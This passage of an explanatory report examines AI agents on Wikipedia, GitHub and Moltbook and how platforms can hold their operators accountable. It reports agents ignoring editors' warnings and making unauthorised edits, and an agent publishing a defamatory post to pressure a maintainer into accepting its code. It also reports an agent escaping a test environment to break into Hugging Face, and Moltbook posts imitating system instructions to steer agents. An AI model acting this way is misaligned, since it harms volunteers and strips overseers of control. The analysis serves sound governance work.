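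Someone was probably still maintaining the agent during the dispute. An editor who searched its public code found evidence that the operator had changed it between early March and the complaint. The Wikipedian wrote to the person believed to be the operator but had received no answer when it published its account.

### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, on an administrators' noticeboard. The account was adding text from a language model to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Blocking those connections would also affect the households that use them.

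HermeneuticMind never disclosed what it was or who ran it. It stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it. Editors therefore had less trouble with it than with TomWikiAssist, which disclosed a great deal and then argued, but they also learned much less about it.

Wikipedia's editors did not need to establish that TomWikiAssist was an AI agent before blocking it, since ignoring warnings is a problem whether a person or an agent does it. Some editors had doubted that the account was an AI, and one replied that Wikipedia would treat a person pretending to be an agent in the same way. That approach is sensible for deciding on a block, but it helps less with finding other accounts that the same operator may be running.

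### The ban on language-model text

On 20 March, English Wikipedia's editors accepted a new rule against using language models to write articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) and Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* give the vote as 40 to 2, while other reports give 44 to 2. On either count, more than 95% of voters were in favour.

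The new rule replaced a narrower one from November 2025, which was only that editors should not use language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (Willison, 2025, *29th November 2025*). An editor could follow the earlier rule and still have a model rewrite half of an existing article.

Wikipedia's new rule on AI writing is a guideline, though news reports often call it a policy. Editors should generally follow guidelines, but exceptions may apply. The guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, and may use some of them after checking that the model has added nothing of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition, under separate rules. Within a week, editors had narrowed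 the first exception from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", as the text in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) shows.

The guideline also protects people who write like a language model. Style alone does not justify a sanction, and editors should consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's main content rules and look at the person's other recent edits. This makes false accusations less likely, but it could also let an agent that cites sources carefully and shows no obvious pattern keep editing for a long time.

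Editors had been discussing protection against AI agents since mid-February, and disputes about language models were already taking up more and more of administrators' time. TomWikiAssist did not cause the change, despite the timing. Lebleu, who blocked the agent, also proposed the guideline, and told Adair that an agent can run "24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one who uses a language model.

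The guideline depends on how someone produced the text, while the older ban on unapproved bots depends on who or what is editing. The table shows how both apply to some typical cases.

| Case | Does it break the ban on unapproved bots? | Does it break the guideline on language-model text? |
|---|---|---|
| A person pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article | No | Yes |
| An unapproved agent writes an article | Yes | Yes |
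| An approved bot writes an article with a language model | No | Yes |
| An unapproved agent repairs broken links | Yes | No |
| An unapproved agent argues on a talk page | Yes | No |

An agent that reverted vandalism would be treated like the one that repairs links. The guideline would not bar it, because restoring an earlier version of a page generates no new text. It would need approval as a bot, and its operator would have to persuade the Bot Approvals Group that a program that chooses its own steps could stay within an approved task.

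### What Wikipedia has done about agents since

English Wikipedia's editors make its rules, and they do not appear to have adopted a separate one for AI agents since March. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, whose opinion is influential but not binding, said in June that Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly because "you can't really trust it enough" (AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). He thought agents could usefully alert editors to news they would otherwise miss.

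Wikipedia has added more software checks. An edit filter has looked for signs of AI-generated text since December 2025, and since September 2026 another has looked for citations that may come from AI tools. The visual editor has also warned people since September 2026 when they paste text containing hidden traces of a chatbot. An agent that submits its edits directly to Wikipedia's servers would not see that warning.

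In October, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits it believed came from agents operated by OpenAI. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, but the Foundation considered a few edits to a citation tool's settings potentially malicious. Nobody had asked for approval, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). The agents had also sent millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's sites, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May.

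Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reports that OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia and had not verified the link to the outage. The Foundation had to investigate to connect the agents with OpenAI, one of the best-known companies in the field, and it announced its findings about five months after the outage. It asked AI companies to make their agents easy for non-profit sites to identify, so that the sites can choose how to deal with them. Volunteers trying to trace one person's agent would have much less information.

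### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code on GitHub. Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026* that the change responded to a request, labeled "Good first issue", for a small speed improvement. Shambaugh rejected the change.

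The agent answered with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. A copy of the link on Longterm Wiki dates the post to 11 February. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent had researched him and got some facts wrong. It later published an apology but left the original post online.

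Shambaugh gives two reasons for the rejection. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit its volunteers' work. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent more time describing it and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to write the code himself. A beginner who completes such a task learns how the project works and may stay to help. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the machine to be worth making, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

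About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to the agent's post instead of his own account or the full discussion. The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. The site admitted the mistake and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh regards this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the people responsible responded to them. Nobody had yet taken responsibility for the agent, MJ Rathbun, which was still submitting code to other projects.

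### What became known about MJ Rathbun's operator

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. By then, the agent had kept running for about six days after the attack. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, which suggests that whoever wrote it controlled the account.

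The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to find out whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran separately from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said that their only reaction to complaints about it was to tell the agent to "act more professional". They did not explain why they had kept the agent running.

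They also published the file of plain-English instructions defining the agent's personality. The file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right, but none to attack anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added. The operator therefore could not be sure that the instructions were still the ones they had approved, as a moderator can with an AutoModerator rule.

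None of this settles whether the agent acted alone. Shambaugh gives his own estimates of the three possibilities:

| Explanation | His estimate | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack on its own | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could, and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent at the time, and waited six days to come forward |
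| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before |

These judgements come from one man, who was the target of the attack. The best evidence that software was at work is the account's GitHub activity, which continued day and night for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours into that period. But the activity cannot rule out a short message from the operator telling the agent to retaliate. A log of the operator's messages might settle whether this happened, but only the operator could supply one.

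Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account then became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that the public could still examine what had happened.

### What the older rules assumed

Wikipedia's speed limit for bots and its warnings about careless mass editing are designed for bots that work fast. Some editors argued that the rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents. Others pointed out that an agent can work at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did. Caps are useful when harm builds up over many small actions, but MJ Rathbun did its harm with a single blog post, so even a total cap of ten actions would not have prevented it.

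The rules also rely on operators to declare their bots, which is reasonable when most operators are volunteers who want approval. TomWikiAssist disclosed that it was an AI agent only after patrollers had flagged its writing, and HermeneuticMind did not disclose it at all. MJ Rathbun identified itself as an OpenClaw agent before the attack, so Shambaugh knew which rule to apply, but he had nobody to complain to.

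Wikipedia expects operators to answer questions themselves, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent to answer for itself. Even operators who do reply may not accept the rules. Libera.Chat, a chat network, requires permission before a bot joins a channel. Its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) mentions several emails from people who seemed to think their agents were exempt.

Libera.Chat's rules include the more useful assumption that a language model may at any time take any action its software allows. An operator who accepted this would not give an agent the ability to publish blog posts about people and then rely on instructions to keep it polite.

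### Should volunteers judge the work on merit alone?

Many people asked Shambaugh why he had not accepted the code if it was good. TomWikiAssist made a similar argument when it defended its edits by saying they cited sources anyone could check. Readers of an encyclopedia mostly care whether an article is accurate, and an accurate article is no worse because software wrote it. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code for its technical faults instead of its author's identity.

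The volunteers' main answer is that somebody has to check the work. Suppose an agent writes ten articles a day and an editor needs half an hour to check the sources of each. That creates five hours of work a day for other people. Even if nine of the ten articles are sound, the editor has to check all ten to find the bad one. A human newcomer's articles also need checking, but the newcomer writes more slowly and may later help check other people's articles.

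Some volunteers also value human authorship for its own sake. Barkeep49, an experienced Wikipedia editor, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that humans write the content, and hoped readers would come to see the advantages. This is a preference about what kind of project Wikipedia should be, so evidence that an agent's articles were accurate would not refute it. Shambaugh's point about beginners is easier to test, since a project could count how many people who start with an easy task are still contributing a year later.

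The merit argument works better for suggestions than for finished edits. If an agent reports a likely spam post or a missing piece of news, as Wales proposed, an editor can check the report before anything on the site changes, and can ignore the agent if its reports are usually wrong. The site would still need to cap reports, as Bluesky's published engine does.

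## Applying the conditions when no operator can be identified

A site that accepts reports from agents will sometimes be unable to find out who runs them, and it will also have to remove posts by agents with unknown operators. When a bot enforces the rules against one of these agents, the moderators and the bot's operator still answer for each action, although they cannot find the person they want to warn or ban. Letting an unidentified agent enforce the rules is much harder to justify, because the site cannot find the person who should correct the agent's mistakes.

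### Who knows the operator

A platform may know an operator whom the public cannot identify. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, a program can register an agent with a single request. A person then claims the agent by email and with a post on X (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026). Moltbook displayed the owner's X account but kept the email address private. If the X account is pseudonymous, the public cannot tell who the owner is, but the company can forward questions to the owner and suspend all of that owner's agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a person as optional, so the company may not have known every owner.

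Sometimes nobody at the platform knows who the operator is, as with HermeneuticMind on Wikipedia, but the company that supplies the language model may. OpenClaw agents usually run on their owners' computers but call on larger models such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *The bot population bomb*. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that this splits the evidence between the platform, which can see what the agent did, and the model company, which can see which customer's account was in use. Neither can match the activity to the account without the other's records.

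Researchers have proposed a way to trace an agent to the account running it. A platform's abuse team puts an unusual string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, into something the agent is about to read. When the agent passes the text to its model, the string enters the model company's logs. The team then asks the company to search a short period of its logs for the string and find the matching account. This worked nearly every time in tests where the operator did not try to evade it. An operator who expects the search can have another program reword everything before the model receives it. Against such operators, the researchers build the signal into features the agent needs for its task, such as a message's combination of topic and tone.

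The method depends on a model company that keeps logs and cooperates. Only authorised bodies, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, could make requests, so a volunteer moderator would have to go through one of them. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so an investigator might have had to ask each company. If an operator runs a model on their own hardware, no model company has logs of its use.

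Without a method like this, even a well-known operator can be hard to trace. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but Chocron and colleagues recount that nobody knew where it came from until the two companies' separate investigations were connected.

An agent may also name an operator without proof, as TomWikiAssist did. Moderators should treat that operator as unknown until the named person confirms the claim. A login is also weak proof. On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database exposed the login tokens of 1.5 million agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone holding a token could post as that agent, so a correctly registered owner might have had nothing to do with a particular post.

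### When the agent is the target

A platform can remove an unidentified agent's posts without any help from the agent's operator. If an agent advertises the fake ticket shop on the music forum, a moderator can confirm that the ad breaks the rules and a bot can remove the copies, whoever posts them. The scope, caps and expiry restrict the forum's own bot, so they still apply when the operator is unknown.

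Sanctions are hard to enforce against a hidden operator, who can replace a blocked account in seconds. Moderators may then be tempted to widen the scope of the sanctions to, for example, "accounts that write like an AI", which would also include people who write that way. Limiting what every new account can do is safer because moderators don't have to guess who is behind it.

Moltbook provides some evidence that this works. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that after the site introduced caps for new agents on 8 February 2026, the number of actions those agents took on their first day fell by 88%. The site's general advice to agents, such as to upvote good posts, had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that hard limits work on agents but soft guidance does not.

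In their own data, though, daily posts fell by about half after Moltbook rewrote the checklist that agents download and follow, adding an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while". This was also only text, but agents carried it out because it was part of their routine. The comparison covers only four days after the change. An operator who wants to spam can also delete the instruction, whereas a cap enforced by the site's servers would still apply.

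Requiring posters to solve a puzzle before each new post seems less useful. Moltbook added such a puzzle on 25 February, and in the following week daily posts rose from about 12,200 to 31,600, while the share flagged as spam nearly doubled to 15.6%. The site relaxed some other rules at the same time, so the puzzle probably did not cause the increase, but it did not prevent it.

An agent can also write appeals with almost no effort. A forum could reasonably allow only one appeal per enforcement action and require the operator to come forward before it lifts a ban for repeated violations. It should not require a name for an ordinary appeal, since the account may belong to a person mistaken for an agent.

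### When the agent asks to enforce

An agent needs a grant to remove other people's posts, and the platform can enforce many of the grant's conditions without knowing who runs the agent.

| Condition | Can the platform impose it without knowing the operator? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes, by checking each action before carrying it out | The confirmed scope may be too wide |
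| Rate cap and total cap | Yes, by counting the actions itself | An operator with many accounts can multiply a cap that applies to each one |
| Expiry | Yes, by storing the end time itself | The same operator may apply again under another name |
| Log | Yes, if the platform keeps it | The log leads to an account and stops there |
| Repair of damage | In part, by restoring posts from the log | Volunteers have to do the work |
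| Answers to questions | No | The agent can reply, but its explanation may be invented |
| Sanctions | Only against the account | The operator can open another |

The platform has to do all of the checking and counting. If an agent keeps its own log or count of removals, the platform is relying on an operator it cannot identify.

The last three conditions exist because mistakes create work and someone needs a reason to avoid them. A forum that cannot reach the operator could look for a substitute.

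### Sponsors

The most direct substitute is a sponsor, a known member of the community who accepts the operator's duties. *moltbook and the ai alignment problem*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues more generally that if a human is legally responsible for an AI's actions, society can use the legal methods it already has. A forum could rely on the sponsor's standing in the community instead of a court. The sponsor would answer questions, repair damage and risk losing moderator rights, much as the operator of a Wikipedia adminbot does.

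The sponsor needs a way to stop the agent and full access to its log, but doesn't need to know the operator's name. Without that access and control, the sponsor would be responsible for an agent they cannot control. A hidden operator might also open an account to sponsor their own agent, so the forum should accept only established members who could take the same enforcement action themselves. Few people may be willing to act as sponsors under these conditions.

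The forum must also decide what happens when a sponsor withdraws. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called VERA, which lets people keep using a shared agent as long as one independent line of authorisation remains valid. Under that rule, an agent with two sponsors would keep running after one quit. This is convenient for a shared office tool, but it would be safer for an agent that removes posts to stop as soon as either sponsor withdraws, because that person may have noticed a fault.

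### Deposits

An operator could stay anonymous and leave money with a third party, which would pay for repairs if the agent did damage. No platform seems to have tried this with unidentified agents, but the minimum size of the deposit is easy to estimate:

deposit ≥ total cap × cost of repairing one wrongful action

If the music forum allows 100 removals, and repairing each mistake takes five minutes of a moderator's time at €24 an hour, the deposit should be at least €200. An operator who wants fifty such grants would have to deposit €10,000, so deposits are an obstacle to anyone using many accounts.

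A deposit that only covers the damage may not deter abuse. Suppose that taking down a rival's announcements is worth €500 to a concert promoter, and that the forum catches such abuse half the time. With a €200 deposit, the promoter expects to lose only €100, far less than the gain. The deposit must exceed the gain divided by the chance of getting caught, which is €500 / 0.5, or €1,000. A hobbyist who wants to help remove spam probably wouldn't put up that much. A forum that kept forfeited deposits would also have a reason to find fault, so someone else should decide disputes.

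### Actions that undo themselves

The forum could instead allow an unidentified agent to take only actions that end automatically. The agent might hide a post for three hours, after which the post reappears unless a moderator has upheld the decision. If the agent can hide 20 posts an hour, no more than 60 are hidden at any time:

posts hidden at once ≤ rate cap × duration

The platform has to run the timer, since Discord's bug showed that bans may stay in place when they depend on a program to lift them. It also has to prevent a second agent from hiding a post that has just reappeared, or fifty agents could keep it hidden for a week by taking turns. Hiding a post for three hours can still do harm if it announces a concert that evening. Spam also reappears if the timer runs out while moderators are asleep.

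### Permission only to propose

An agent that is only allowed to propose enforcement actions needs the least accountability, because a moderator makes each decision and answers for it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a similar distinction in computer security, where a system called SAGA treats permission to contact an agent separately from permission for the requests that follow. A forum could likewise accept messages from any agent without letting those agents remove anything.

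If reading a proposal takes 30 seconds, a thousand proposals an hour would require more than eight moderators working without a break, so the forum needs a cap on proposals. The experiment with illegal posts also found that people are prone to accept wrong advice when it comes as a single confident suggestion, so moderators need to see the post before they read the agent's reasons.

For most forums, it is sensible to start by letting an unidentified agent only propose actions. If its proposals are usually right, the forum could then let it hide content temporarily, but anything more lasting should require a sponsor. Deposits seem most useful for companies that want to protect a commercial secret and can afford them.

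### Fifty accounts under one operator

A cap on each account restricts an operator only if the operator has few accounts. With a cap of 20 actions an hour each, fifty accounts can take 1,000 actions an hour. The table compares this with a shared cap of 60 actions an hour for the whole task.

| Accounts under one hidden operator | Actions an hour with a cap of 20 per account | Actions an hour if the accounts also share a cap of 60 |
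|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 200 | 60 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 88 | 1,760 | 60 |

The last row uses the average number of agents per owner on Moltbook, where Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 owners. The average for active agents was probably much lower. Anyone could register an unlimited number of agents in a loop, so a few people may have created most of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only about 121,000 accounts posted during a 40-day period.

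A cap on posts per account stops a careless flooder. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that one Moltbook account posted 4,999 times in one minute on 31 January. That account and a second one, probably run by the same operator, produced 7,179 spam posts that day. A cap of 20 posts an hour would have limited the two accounts to 40 an hour between them. The operator could still have published 4,999 posts in an hour by using 250 accounts, which would not have been very hard because registration was free and unlimited.

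The shared cap needs a single counter that reserves part of the cap before each action. Suppose agents have used 99 of a grant's 100 removals when two of them find spam at the same moment. If the platform counts removals only after they happen, both agents see one removal left and both go ahead. With fifty agents, the overrun could be much larger. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a design for checking what people and agents may do on someone's behalf, which avoids this by reserving part of the overall limit before issuing a single-use credential.

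A hidden operator could still have fifty agents ask for fifty slightly different grants. With a total cap of 100 removals each, that would allow 5,000 removals. The platform therefore also needs an overall limit for all unidentified agents combined, such as 200 removals a day. A single attacker could use up this shared allowance, as in Bluesky's published rules engine. That matters less if human moderators and agents with sponsors have separate allowances, because the spam rules that the forum depends on would continue to work.

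Platforms can also try to detect which accounts have the same operator, but an operator can give its agents different names, writing styles and internet connections. A shared cap still applies if detection fails.

### False reports and false confirmations

An operator with many accounts can also fake agreement. On Stack Exchange, an operator with four accounts could cast all four of the spam flags needed to delete a harmless post. If that post entered the pool of recent spam, that operator would have supplied both the reports and the confirmed case. Mjolnir is better protected because moderators choose whose reports count.

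Agents under different operators may not be independent either. 10a Labs found Moltbook posts that imitated system instructions, directing any agent that read them to upvote or follow an account. It did not measure how many agents obeyed. But if someone used a hidden instruction to make agents report a member's post as spam, the forum might receive dozens of reports from agents whose owners had never met and did not know what their agents were doing. The forum should treat such reports together as a single reason to review the post, however many arrive.

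The same concern applies more strongly to the person who confirms a grant, because a second moderator's agreement adds nothing if both accounts belong to one operator. So the forum has to verify the confirmer separately from the agent, and the confirmer should not be the agent's operator.

A login or password, which Wikipedia accepts from people who direct bots, may be too weak when the moderator also runs an agent. OpenClaw can give an agent lasting access to its owner's files and let it run commands on the owner's computer, so the agent might be able to confirm its own proposal through the moderator's open browser. A security key that someone has to touch, or a prompt on a separate phone, would make this much harder. A puzzle meant to tell people from programs would be a poor substitute, since a language model can solve the one Moltbook uses.

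### What proposed credentials would prove

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways for agents to identify themselves. Chan and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes how a unique identifier could link an action to an agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), they propose giving an ID to each running instance, such as a single chat session, and letting anyone who deals with that instance look up related information. They consider IDs most worthwhile where a system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting real people.

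*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID would let a site act against the one agent causing harm. On a forum, this could mean stopping a faulty agent while others from the same company continue. Sites that deal only with agents could require an ID. Requiring one would be harder for a site like Wikipedia, where people, ordinary programs and agents all use the same pages and most software has no ID.

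*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a person create a digital authorisation for a particular agent. A site can then check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has allowed it to do certain things. Such proposals build on OAuth, the standard that Wikipedia already prefers for bots that act on a user's direction. The authorisation can cover only powers the person has, so a moderator can let an agent remove posts but an ordinary member cannot.

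The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on a system called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes that address. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then recognise, limit or block all requests signed under that address.

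A valid signature does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The system is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents, so it does not stop an operator from abandoning one address and setting up another.

In its simplest form, the signature covers only the name of the site and a few technical fields, so anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires (the recommended maximum is 24 hours). For example, someone could steal the signature from a request to read a page and attach it to a request to block someone. A forum that accepts enforcement requests should require the signature to cover the type of request, the page and the full content, all of which the draft allows, and should refuse to accept the same signature twice.

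A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets an agent's provider publish its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. A site could compare the declared rate with the actual one, but the provider writes the card, so its claims still need to be checked.

Industry has worked more on payments than on moderation. *Provable Authority* describes protocols from Google, from OpenAI and Stripe, and from Visa. Google's protocol attaches a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction. A moderator could similarly confirm a grant by signing its exact scope and caps, so that the agent could not change them afterwards.

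| Proposal | What a successful check proves | What remains unknown | Adoption by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Which instance acted, along with anything the issuer has verified | How carefully the issuer checked | Research proposal |
| Authenticated delegation | That a particular person gave the agent certain permissions | Whether that person is honest or looked at the case | Research proposal based on existing login standards |
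| Web Bot Auth | That someone with a key published at a certain address signed the request | Who that is, and whether anyone authorised the action | Draft standard with some early use |
| Google's payment protocol | That a user authorised a particular transaction | Whether the method would suit moderation | Published for online payments |

Web Bot Auth is probably the closest to general use on websites. People at Cloudflare and Google wrote it, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already checks the signatures, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. The post gives the end of April 2026 as the working group's target for submitting its standards for approval. The September version is still an early draft, so the group appears to have missed that date.

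These checks help a forum find somebody to ask when a removal is wrong, but they don't ensure that removals are correct. Authenticated delegation helps most because it leads to a person.

### The case for anonymous operators

People have good reasons to run an agent without giving their names. Someone who removes abuse from a forum may become a target of that abuse, which is why Matrix bots can issue bans under the bot's name instead of the moderator's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that IDs could help attackers single out particular agents and their users. Meunier and Major recommend that a signing key represent a role or a company, because a key that belongs to one person would let sites track that person.

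Collecting names also creates records that could be stolen. Moltbook's faulty database exposed about 35,000 email addresses along with the login tokens. A volunteer-run forum is unlikely to protect such records better than a company would, so it may be wiser not to have them.

Request signing could also disadvantage small operators. It is cheaper than renting a dedicated block of internet addresses, the older way to make a bot recognisable, but it still requires a website and some skill. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence that a sender is automated or evading anything. Sites may nevertheless start rejecting unsigned requests because that is the easiest policy, and hobbyists would then lose access that large companies keep.

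A forum can hold people responsible without learning their names, as Wikipedia does with pseudonymous bot operators. Alternatively, Chocron and colleagues propose tracing operators only after harm, so that agents need not disclose an owner all the time. This would protect most operators' privacy, but it would also create a way to unmask people. Their design requires model companies to verify, limit and record every tracing request, but the police would be among those able to make requests, and in some countries they might do so to find a critic.

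A forum can let anonymous agents read, post within limits and make proposals, and require a reachable person only for enforcement. People can ignore an opinion posted by an anonymous agent, but an agent that removes posts or blocks accounts affects people who never agreed to deal with it, and they need someone who can correct its mistakes. That person could be a sponsor, which would let the operator stay anonymous.

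### Agents as moderators on Moltbook

Moltbook is the clearest example from 2026 of an agent moderating a platform. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, partly run and moderate the site, according to Built In's *Meet Moltbook, the Social Media Site Where AI Agents Run Wild*. Schlicht told NBC News of the agent, "I have no idea what he's doing," as quoted in Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts*. Identifying an operator therefore does not ensure oversight, since Schlicht was well known but could not explain his agent's actions.

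It is hard to tell how well the agent moderated without a record of what it removed. 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days and classed 3,378 of them as malicious, including scams and attempts to steal login details. Those posts were available to collect, but nobody knows how many others the agent had already removed.

Ordinary agents on Moltbook could also moderate by voting, but they rarely downvoted anything. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. The ten accounts with the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. A statistical model classified that content, so some of the labels will be wrong, but mislabeling could not plausibly explain a ratio of 368 upvotes per downvote.

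Agents sometimes objected in words. *MoltNet* (2026) examines reactions to repetitive posts for a protocol called mbc-20. Of 60 communities that discussed these posts without being overrun by them, 30 complained. This suggests that agents can recognise unwanted content, which is useful for making proposals, but complaining does not remove the posts.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and changed the platform's terms within days. Digital Today reports that users must now "take full responsibility" for what their agents do. The rule also covers failures to act, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Under these terms, the user is responsible for an agent that posts a scam, provided that Meta can find the user.

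The conditions do not settle who is responsible when a moderating agent wrongly removes a post. The post belongs to a user, and the agent works for the site. If the platform runs the agent, the company is the obvious responsible party, and the EU's Digital Services Act would generally support that conclusion for users in the EU. If Moltbook let its members' agents moderate individual communities, its terms would seem to make each member responsible for their agent's removals, even if the member had never read any of them.
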